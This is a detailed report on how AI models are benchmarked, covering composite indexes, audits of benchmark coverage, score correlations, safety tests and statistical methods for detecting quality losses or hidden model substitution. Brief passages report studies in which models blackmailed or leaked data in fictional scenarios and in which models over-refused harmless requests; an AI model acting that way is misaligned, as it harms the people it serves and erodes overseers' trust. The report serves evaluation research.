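Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes a widely used composite score called the Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the nine tests in version 5.0.1 and their weights.

| Category | Test | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with many source files | 15% |
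| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several office programs | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work at a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 | Hard physics problems | 10% |
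| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions: accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | 10% |

Each category gets a quarter of the total, which looks like a convention rather than a measurement of what users need. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets other weights for particular professions, based on how often each capability comes up in the field's real tasks. In the finance and accounting index, AA-Briefcase counts for 30 per cent, twice its share of the general index.

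Many qualities have no weight in the general index. Artificial Analysis also tests visual reasoning, health advice, the ability to follow precise instructions, and performance in 16 languages (not including Welsh), but it reports these results separately. Neither the index nor the list of additional tests includes a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests.

Suppose a new version of a model is better at programming but gives false answers more often and is worse in languages other than English. Its other scores stay the same.

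| Test | Weight | Old version | New version | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 40 | 52 | +1.8 |
| Avoiding false answers | 5% | 70 | 50 | −1.0 |
| Multilingual test | 0% | 85 | 70 | 0 |
| Total | | | | +0.8 |

The index rises by 0.8 points even though the share of false answers has gone from 30 to 50 per cent. A reader who looks only at the total sees an improvement and misses both losses, which are visible in the separate results.

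How much a test affects the index depends on how its scores are scaled and how widely they spread, as well as on its published weight. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons, which Artificial Analysis converts to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 200 Elo points adds 10 points on that test and 1.5 to the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would add 3 to the index. To see the effect of spread, suppose two tests each have a weight of 10 per cent, and rival models score between 60 and 65 on one and between 10 and 60 on the other. The first can move a model by up to half a point on the index, and the second by up to five.

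A model with very uneven scores can also get an unremarkable total. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science.

### What audits of benchmarks have counted

One index covers only a small sample of what evaluators test, so several groups have surveyed benchmarks more widely. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They grouped the criticisms they found under nine headings, including poor documentation, gaming of results and too much focus on text. They also criticise testing a model once, in isolation, even though people use it repeatedly and alongside other software.

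The researchers started from one well-known critique and followed citations in both directions, keeping only work mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. This is a sensible way to collect criticisms, but it cannot show how common the faults are, because papers about benchmarks that work well were excluded.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, which 29 experts read and coded. In 81 per cent of the benchmarks, at least part of the scoring used exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. Human ratings were part of the scoring in 13 per cent, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. About 12 per cent took all their questions from readily available data. These figures support the earlier suspicion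 that benchmark designers often choose what to test by how easy it is to test.

Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues use the AIME mathematics competition to show how a convenient source of questions can mislead. Students sit AIME without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore would not predict how well it handles large numbers, which are a weakness of language models.

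The percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also counts each benchmark once, regardless of how many developers use it.

Other audits compare benchmarks with a list of things that might matter. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used the American labour market in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and had a language model match about 10,000 of the tasks to a US government catalogue of occupations and work activities. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6 per cent of American employment. Management accounted for 1.4 per cent of the matched examples and legal work for 0.3 per cent, though the researchers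 classify 88 per cent of management work and 70 per cent of legal work as digital. They think benchmark builders favour tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results.

Estimates of coverage depend on what counts as covering an activity. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found at least one task for 35 of the catalogue's 41 general work activities (85 per cent). *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found none for 17, all of them physical or managerial. Some of the matches are also loose. Of the 21 benchmarks matched to "assisting and caring for others", nine are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

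*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmarks with the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act, which names capabilities and tendencies that could make a general-purpose model dangerous on a large scale. The researchers used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the Code's categories. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to state falsehoods and 31.2 per cent unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

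Those zeros apply only to the six benchmarks, and MMLU supplied 59 per cent of the questions. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluation, although their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. The largest category is probably inflated, because almost any factual question can also count as a test for false statements. The audit shows that a regulator could learn little about loss of control from these benchmarks, but it does not show that developers fail to test for it elsewhere. A later project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), sorts benchmark results by risk category, shows which benchmarks each score comes from, and lets users choose how to combine them.

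### How well scores predict one another

Gaps in coverage would matter much less if models that do well on the tested tasks nearly always did well on the others. There is good evidence of this pattern for tests of capability. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between about 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

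Principal component analysis summarises many such correlations at once. It looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component, and calculates how much of the total variation that one number accounts for. It then looks for a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If there are *k* tests, all scaled to have the same variance, and every pair has a positive correlation *r*, the first component's share is

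(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

With 12 unrelated tests, the first principal component explains only 8 per cent of the variance in standardized scores. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.79, it explains 81 per cent, and one number describes a model's results fairly well.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, which had an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a closely related method on data from the same company and found a similar share. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a larger share for five well-known tests. The share was smaller in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covered more varied benchmarks and had to estimate many missing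 scores. It was also smaller in *CogBattery* (2026), a set of cognitive tasks modelled on those psychologists give to people.

| Study | Tests | Models | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and code | 19 | 90% |
| Zhu | 12 benchmarks | 96 configurations | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 10 benchmarks | 156 | 75% |
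| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Those with at least 8 scores | About 50% |
| *CogBattery* | Cognitive tasks | 54 | 39% |

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which appeared in the previous section, assumes that one number is enough. Epoch AI places every model on a single scale and fits a curve for each benchmark that converts a position on the scale into an expected score. A logistic curve of this kind has the form

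expected score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *d*))),

where *C* is the model's index, *d* is the index at which a model would score 50 per cent, and *s* is the steepness of the curve. If *s* is 0.1, a model 10 points above *d* should score 73 per cent and a model 30 points above it 95 per cent. This lets Epoch compare models that share few tests, including old models with new ones. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but the range is from 0.46 to 0.96. At 0.46, it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that benchmark.

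Those benchmarks all help determine the index, so some agreement is automatic. Zhu ran a harder test by leaving out one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the others. For four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, the plain average of the remaining 11 accounted for 77 per cent of the variation between models. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent. So someone could have made a good guess at a model's score on banking tasks from its other scores.

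The prediction is good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but its typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If errors are independent between models, two models with the same average will typically differ by about 0.67 standard deviations on the benchmark left out. The test was also somewhat easier than predicting a new kind of work, because the predictors always included the other three professional benchmarks.

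### Why high correlations can coexist with trade-offs

Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which raises every correlation. In Zhu's data, release timing and scale alone accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in the professional benchmarks. Epoch notes that one of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, which almost any test would rank in much the same order.

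Two qualities can rise together across the field and still trade off among versions of one model. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of general progress, with a variance of 3, and a specialised part, with a variance of 1. Training effort spent on one speciality is not available for the other, so the specialised parts have a correlation of −0.5. The next table shows the correlation between the two tests in three groups of models.

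| Models compared | Variance of general progress | Correlation between the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 3 | +0.63 |
| Models from one short period | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Versions with equal general progress | 0 | −0.50 |

The first component would account for 81 per cent of the variation in the full set, a typical figure for real benchmarks, even though every developer in this example faces a trade-off.

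The example shows only that high correlations do not rule out trade-offs. To find out whether trade-offs exist, researchers have tried to remove the effect of time. Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date predicts, and the leading factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This drop is highly uncertain, with an interval of −5 to 33 percentage points. Krakauer divided models into periods and found that the first component's share of the variation in four tests fell from 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. But only four models in the last period have complete results. With so few, even four unrelated tests would typically produce a first component of around 60 per cent, so the fall is very weak evidence so far.

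Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability governs most tasks, so whatever improves it improves them all. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. Results on existing benchmarks would look much the same in both cases. Unscored qualities would improve automatically in the deep case, but in the contingent case they would be neglected unless someone had another reason to work on them.

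Experiments are more informative here than correlations, because researchers can train one ability and measure how the others change. In the training experiments described earlier, reinforcement learning on mathematics improved some abilities it did not target and weakened others, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. Epoch proposes testing models on something so unusual that developers could not have prepared for it, but outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure what is unusual.

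These studies cover only a selection of benchmarks. Zhu left a visual benchmark out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it, and nobody can calculate a correlation for a quality that has no test. The drop to 39 per cent in *CogBattery* suggests that less familiar tests agree less. Its results are also a reason not to rely on intuitions about people, since human scores on its working-memory tasks had a correlation of 0.32, compared with only 0.08 for the models' scores.

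Some of the agreement between benchmarks may come from the format of the tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and studied what made pairs of benchmarks rank the models similarly. A shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model, predicted agreement better than a shared stated purpose. In a suite of tests with similar formats, one ability can therefore seem to predict another when both scores partly reflect skill at that kind of test.

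### What the second component represents

In Epoch AI's analysis, one component explained half the variation in scores. Most of the rest looked like noise, but a second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weights to tests of video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

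Some of the second component's weights have to be negative, because the first component has positive weights on every test and the method requires the two sets of weights to be at right angles. The mixture of signs is therefore not in itself evidence of a trade-off. A negative weight on mathematics means that "Claude-like" models did worse at it than their general level would suggest, but they may still have been improving.

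The pattern fits what Anthropic was known to be working on. Epoch suggests that the company concentrated on agentic programming and that, without separate investment, its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If so, the models missed an improvement, as Wang and Huang's theory predicts for qualities with little weight. Fable 5.1 later led GPT-6 Astra in software engineering but not in mathematics, which is consistent with this explanation, though neither result shows that a model got worse.

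### Safety measures

Agreement is much weaker once the tests include safety, though *Safetywashing* (2024), the first large study of the subject, found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. The paper's main concern was that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

Desai and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test for social bias. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy agree more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. Developers of commercial models often report no other measure of bias, so readers may mistake an improvement in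 reasoning for a reduction in bias.

In the same study, more capable models tended to score worse on other safety measures, such as tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A composite of capability tests could still predict qualities like these, but a higher composite score would then predict worse results. Rankings from benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often agreed weakly or not at all. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviours.

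*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, compared models within the same family. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, the capability score rose by 0.71 points while the harm-avoidance score fell by 0.09. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, capability rose by 0.61 and harm avoidance by 0.11. The changes in harm avoidance are too small to show a decline, but it clearly did not improve as much as capability.

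Correlations from small groups of models can mislead in either direction. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared tests of AI agents and at first found a trade-off among seven models. Those that completed fewer harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour (correlation −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

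The researchers also compared a measure of factual knowledge with two other kinds of behaviour. More knowledgeable models tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). They also tended to avoid blackmail and leaks less often in fictional scenarios, but this correlation shrank from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 when the comparison was extended to 40. The relationship may be negative, but it looks too weak to base a prediction on.

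Safety scores can also be high for the wrong reasons. On AgentHarm, one of the tests in that study, a model's safety score is 1 minus the share of a harmful task that it completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails scores the same as one that refuses. The highest score, 0.89, went to Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the study. On another test, R-Judge, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models, because the main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe behaviour and just over half the records are unsafe. If a fraction *p* of the records is unsafe, that strategy scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

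A broad composite score predicts fairly well how models will do on similar capability tests it leaves out, at least when the models differ greatly, but it predicts safety results poorly. Even two safety tests with the same name may give conflicting results.

### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

A benchmark that cannot support one decision may still be useful for another. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that researchers who defend benchmarks and their critics often have different uses in mind. The defenders want a compass that shows which of two models is better, while the critics want a certificate that a model is good enough to use. Educational researchers similarly distinguish formative evaluation, which helps improve a programme during development, from summative evaluation, which judges the finished result.

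Koyejo's main example is from image recognition. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new pictures for ImageNet, a standard benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. The old scores therefore overstated how well the models would do on new pictures, but could still be used to rank them. Koyejo calls this a proof of possibility rather than a general law, because the order can change if some developers train for a test more than others.

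The new pictures tested the same ability as the old ones. A ranking that holds on fresh questions of the same kind is no evidence about qualities that neither set covers. A benchmark can therefore correctly show that a new version of a model is better at programming without showing that it has become worse at something else.

People who build benchmarks disagree about how far to generalise from them. On a podcast from Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argued that a good score shows a model can do tasks like those in the test, and that people go wrong mainly by expecting more. For example, GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, supplies all the necessary documents and asks for a finished file, so people should not expect a model that succeeds on it to automate whole jobs. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch, was less comfortable with this view. In 2020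 he would have expected a model that scored 50 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to affect the economy much more than such models did. He suspects that long, messy work is inherently difficult to fit into a test, and that "very similar tasks" is too vague to settle how far to generalise.

The two uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A developer misled by a benchmark during training usually wastes some of its own time and money, but a bad model that passes a final check harms users who had no part in the testing. A company that distrusts the available benchmarks can first try the model on its own work, as Epoch did. Regulators often have to decide before a system is in use, and developers will optimise for whatever test appears in the rules. Eriksson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models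 pose systemic risks. Koyejo points out that certificates exist in narrower fields, such as medical devices and aviation, but that nobody yet has one for systems that can be used for almost anything.

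## Detecting a loss when an earlier version is available for comparison

Developers who keep the previous version of a model can compare it directly with the new one, without relying on correlations between benchmarks. Audio engineers can likewise compare a compressed recording with the original, and their formal listening tests have safeguards that most model evaluations lack.

### Listening tests

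The ITU standard *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (BS.1116, 2015) covers flaws too small to notice without a carefully controlled test. An expert listener switches freely between three versions of a short excerpt. Version A is always the original. One of B and C is the original again, called the hidden reference, and the other is the compressed version. Neither the listener nor the experimenter knows which is which. The listener grades both against A, from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

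The hidden reference guards against imagined flaws. A listener who expects compression to sound bad may hear problems that aren't there, but will hear them about as often in the hidden reference as in the compressed version. A model evaluation can use a second set of answers from the unmodified model in the same way, labelled so that graders cannot tell its source. If graders rate the second set lower than the first, a similar gap between the first set and the new version's answers is weak evidence of a loss.

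If listeners hear no difference, the codec may be excellent or the test may be too insensitive. ITU does not accept a finding of no difference until the experimenters have shown that the test could have revealed one. They can do this with anchors, which are versions of the audio with known damage. A companion standard for testing more obvious damage, ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), requires two anchors in every trial, one copy of the original with everything above 3.5 kilohertz removed and another with everything above 7 kilohertz removed.

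Under this second standard, BS.1534 or MUSHRA, listeners rate up to 12 versions of an excerpt from 0 to 100. Experimenters exclude anyone who rates the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15 per cent of excerpts, or who rates the 7-kilohertz anchor above 90 on more than 15 per cent. But if more than a quarter of the listeners rate that anchor above 90 on the same excerpt, the filter probably did little damage to that excerpt, and experimenters do not exclude anyone for that score. An anchor for a language model could be a 3-bit version already known to write bad code. An evaluation that cannot distinguish this version from the original will not detect subtler losses.

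Easy material can also hide a difference. Both standards require excerpts that stress the codec under test, such as the castanets and the solo voice that caused trouble for early audio encoders. No collection of excerpts is hard for every codec, so experts must search again for each test. They may use anything that could plausibly be broadcast, but not artificial sounds designed to break one codec. For a quantized language model, the equivalent would be realistic requests on which quantization often hurts performance, such as questions about very long documents or translation from Malayalam. A fixed benchmark may not include such requests, because it uses the same questions for every model and every kind of change.

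Under BS.1116, listeners treat any audible difference from the original as a flaw, so they do not need a list of possible flaws. That rule would not work for language models, because a question can have many good answers. Evaluators therefore need a way to decide which differences matter.

### Which answers changed, and in which direction

When each answer is either right or wrong, the simplest method is to give both versions the same questions and look only at those that exactly one version got right. For example, on a test of 5,000 questions, a new version might get 90 wrong that the old one got right, and 60 right that the old one got wrong, so its accuracy falls by 0.6 points. If the versions were equally good, each of these 150 changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and there would be 90 or more losses less than 1 per cent of the time. The fall is therefore probably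 real. An evaluator who analysed the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions would miss it, because the difference would have a standard error of 1 point at accuracies near 50 per cent.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied this method, a one-sided form of McNemar's test, to versions of several models on about 25,000 questions. They first reran an unmodified Llama model with the same setup, then with different software, on one processor instead of eight, and on older hardware. Between 1.3 and 2.8 per cent of results changed, although the model was the same and the software made no random choices. Computers round when they add long lists of numbers, so the order of addition can slightly change the answer. The test correctly found no decline in all four cases.

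Two compressed versions of the same model had nearly the same churn, but only one measurably lost accuracy, which shows why the direction of the changes matters. The first version, with parameters and intermediate values rounded to 8 bits, changed 8.7 per cent of results, and its accuracy was 0.04 points higher. The second kept its original parameters but rounded stored calculations about the earlier text to 8 bits. It changed 9.0 per cent of results, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points, a drop that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tests.

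Combining all the questions works best when a loss affects many tasks. Kübler and colleagues also used a test based on the most significant drop on any single task. For one 8-bit version, the combined result had a 21 per cent probability of arising by chance, but the most significant drop on a single task had a probability of only 1.4 per cent, so the average had probably hidden a loss on that task. Running several tests raises the risk of a false alarm, to as much as 15 per cent for the three that the researchers used together.

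They also found a way to choose more informative questions. They ran the unmodified model ten times, with some randomness, on 12,032 questions and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. This removed nearly half the questions but kept 86 to 89 per cent of those on which two compressed versions differed from the original. The method is somewhat like the search for hard excerpts, but it selects questions that the original model answers inconsistently. A new fault could also affect questions that the original always answers correctly, which this method drops.

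### Comparing probabilities

Right and wrong answers are a coarse measure. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities can change a good deal before its answer does. Developers of compressed models often measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which appeared earlier as a measure of drift during training. If the original gives outcome *i* a probability *p*ᵢ and the new version gives it *q*ᵢ, the divergence is

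KL = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

Suppose there are two possible outcomes, "yes" and "no", and the original gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the new version gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. Identical probabilities would give zero. Both versions still give "yes" the higher probability, so a count of changed answers would not detect the change.

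A version that gave "yes" a probability of 0.962 would also have a divergence of about 0.037. If "yes" is correct, that version has improved and the other has got worse, even though both have the same divergence.

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether divergence from the original model is a useful guide for choosing between compressed versions. They measured divergence on Wikipedia text and quality on a range of benchmarks for 28 compressed versions of a Qwen model and 41 of a programming model called Devstral. Across all versions, higher divergence went with lower quality, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant.

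This result follows partly from how the researchers defined the close group, because they set its boundary at a level of divergence below which the correlation was not significant. With so few versions, the test could also have missed a moderate correlation. A second experiment gives better support. When only one of two compressed versions solved a programming problem, it was the version with the lower divergence just 42 to 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

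The researchers explain this by splitting the change in accuracy into two parts:

change in accuracy = churn × (2*f* − 1),

where *f* is the share of changed results that are improvements. With 12 per cent churn, accuracy falls by 1.2 points if *f* is 45 per cent and rises by 1.2 points if it is 55 per cent. Among the close versions, divergence predicted churn well for Qwen (a correlation of 0.94) and moderately for Devstral (0.55), but it said little about *f*. A large divergence is therefore a good reason to test a version further, and a small one is a poor reason to choose it over another.

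### Do two services run the same model?

Calculating KL divergence requires the model's probabilities, but many commercial services return only text. A customer may still want to know whether a service has changed its model, or whether a company that offers Meta's Llama is running the version Meta published. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, using a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

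Their test collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both the original and the service. It then counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. Suppose that two answers from the original match at 6 positions on average, two answers from the service at 8, and one answer from each at 5. The test statistic is 6 + 8 − 2 × 5 = 4. If both sources ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. The auditor can estimate how large a value chance could produce by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two collections and recalculating the statistic.

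In trials with known changes, the test had a median detection rate of 77 per cent against quantized and watermarked models. Training a Llama model briefly on programming examples also changed its continuations of Wikipedia articles enough for the test to detect. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 services from nine companies, for less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had published. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

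Three of the 11 services passed with Wikipedia prompts and failed only with programming or chat prompts. The size of a difference was a weak predictor of its effect. On a programming benchmark, it accounted for only 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy gaps, partly because two bad models can give very different wrong answers.

A customer can also use this method over time, by saving a service's answers today and comparing them with new ones next month, without access to the model. But providers can legitimately change settings that alter the text, such as the amount of randomness, penalties for repetition or a default system prompt. A dishonest provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider cannot treat them differently.

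*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a method meant to allow for legitimate settings as well. The researchers first adapted the two earlier tests and adjusted them to tolerate such settings, but neither could then detect a service that replaced 10 per cent of 200 answers. Their method uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. It adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, which usually come from settings, and counts the individual answers that remain very surprising. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 honest services. In 13 of 16 trials with 10 per cent substitution, it detected the substitute at least 69 per cent of the time. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one of these the method never detected it. Successive versions of a model can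 therefore be among the hardest to tell apart from their text alone.

### Showing that two versions are equally good

A test that finds no difference may simply have been too small to detect one. In Singh's collection of 1,707 published comparisons, 23 per cent showed a detectable difference in accuracy, and 7 per cent had enough evidence to establish that the accuracies were within 2 points of each other. In 71 per cent, the evidence was too weak for either conclusion.

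To establish equality, an evaluator must first declare an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as equal. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin of 2 points, one test must rule out that the new version is worse by 2 points or more, and the other that it is better by 2 points or more. If each test allows a 5 per cent risk of error, both pass only when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2, and they always pass when it does.

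Suppose accuracy fell by 0.5 points. If the standard error is 0.6, the interval runs from about −1.5 to +0.5, and the versions are equivalent within the margin. If the standard error is 1.2, the interval runs from about −2.5 to +1.5, so the evaluator cannot conclude that the versions are equivalent or that they differ.

The number of questions needed depends on churn. On each question, the difference between the two versions is −1, 0 or +1. If gains and losses are equally common, the variance of this difference is simply the churn *c*. Singh therefore calculates the number of questions as

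*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *c*/*m*²,

where *m* is the margin. The 1.645 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk of wrongly passing each test, and the 0.842 to a 20 per cent risk of wrongly failing it.

Singh's main example compares two 4-bit versions of a Qwen model, made with GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their average accuracies over five calibration samples were 74.28 and 73.70 per cent, 0.58 points apart. But 9.12 per cent of results were right with GPTQ and wrong with AWQ, and 8.54 per cent were the reverse, which makes the churn 17.66 per cent. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives a required sample of 2,730 questions, nearly three times as many as the experiment used.

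With this much churn, a single run on 1,000 questions could not have established equality, whatever the scores, because its 90 per cent interval would extend about 2.2 points either side of the result. Averaging over the five calibration samples narrows the interval, but Singh's 95 per cent interval still runs from −2.24 to +1.34 points. Singh chose this example for clarity, and it has the highest ratio of churn to net change of the eight in the experiment.

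Even 2,730 questions are too few for Singh's stated aim of an 80 per cent chance of confirming that two equally good versions are equal. Both one-sided tests must pass, and each has a 20 per cent chance of failing, so the chance of success is only 60 per cent. To reach 80 per cent, each test can have only a 10 per cent chance of failing, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and raises the requirement to 3,781 questions. If the true difference is 0.58 points rather than zero, only 1.42 points of the margin remain, and the evaluator needs about 5,400 questions.

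Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed, but a harder benchmark does not necessarily require more. By Singh's formula, testing a typical compressed model takes 2,164 questions on MMLU and only 749 on GPQA, which is harder, because typical churn is 14.0 per cent on MMLU and 4.8 per cent on GPQA.

Singh proposes five rules for reporting a comparison, none of which the published claims in the earlier audit fully met:

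- Declare the margin in advance.
- Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
- Report churn as well as the net accuracy change.
- State how many questions the test needed and how many it used.
- Release both versions' results on every question.

The last rule is the most useful for finding hidden losses, because it lets other people look for patterns the developer did not consider. An overall score can stay within a 2-point margin despite a serious decline on some questions. If 5 per cent of the questions are in Welsh and accuracy on those falls by 20 points while the rest stays the same, the overall score falls by only 1 point. Users who depend on Welsh need a separate margin for Welsh accuracy and enough Welsh questions to measure it.

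The comparison also requires scoring both versions in the same way. In one of Singh's experiments, changing the program that extracts the final answer from a model's text raised measured accuracy from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent, although the text was the same.

### Measuring the quality of longer answers

Many answers are not simply right or wrong. Kaplan's September 2026 study, the source of the earlier comparison of 3-bit and 4-bit models, uses an AI judge to rate such answers from 1 to 7, with controls much like those in a listening test.

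The first control is the second run of the unmodified model, which corresponds to the hidden reference. The difference between the two runs shows how much ratings vary when the model has not changed, and averaging their ratings reduces the effect of one unusually good or bad answer.

The second control checks the software. In speculative decoding, a faster model proposes several tokens at a time, and the full model accepts or replaces them under a rule that leaves its own probabilities unchanged. Suppose the faster model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the full model gives it 0.9. The rule accepts every "yes" and half of the "no" answers, and changes the other half to "yes". The final probability of "yes" is then 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, the same as the full model's. Any loss of quality under this strict rule therefore points to a fault in the software, and the control exposed two such faults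 during development.

Neither control shows that the judge can recognise a bad answer. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would find no difference in either case. Kaplan therefore included two versions with known damage, as a listening test includes anchors. Both skipped the model's later layers and had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier experiments.

The table gives the average change in rating over 220 prompts, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The first row compares the second run of the unmodified model with the first run, and the other rows compare each version with the average of both runs. Kaplan did not test the versions with skipped layers on Llama.

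| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, second run | −0.05 (−0.18 to +0.08) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.25) |
| Speculative decoding, strict rule | +0.05 (−0.06 to +0.16) | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01) |
| Speculative decoding, lenient rule | −0.02 (−0.14 to +0.10) | −0.10 (−0.23 to +0.03) |
| 4 bits | +0.01 (−0.10 to +0.12) | −0.10 (−0.24 to +0.04) |
| 3 bits | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) | −1.84 (−2.08 to −1.60) |
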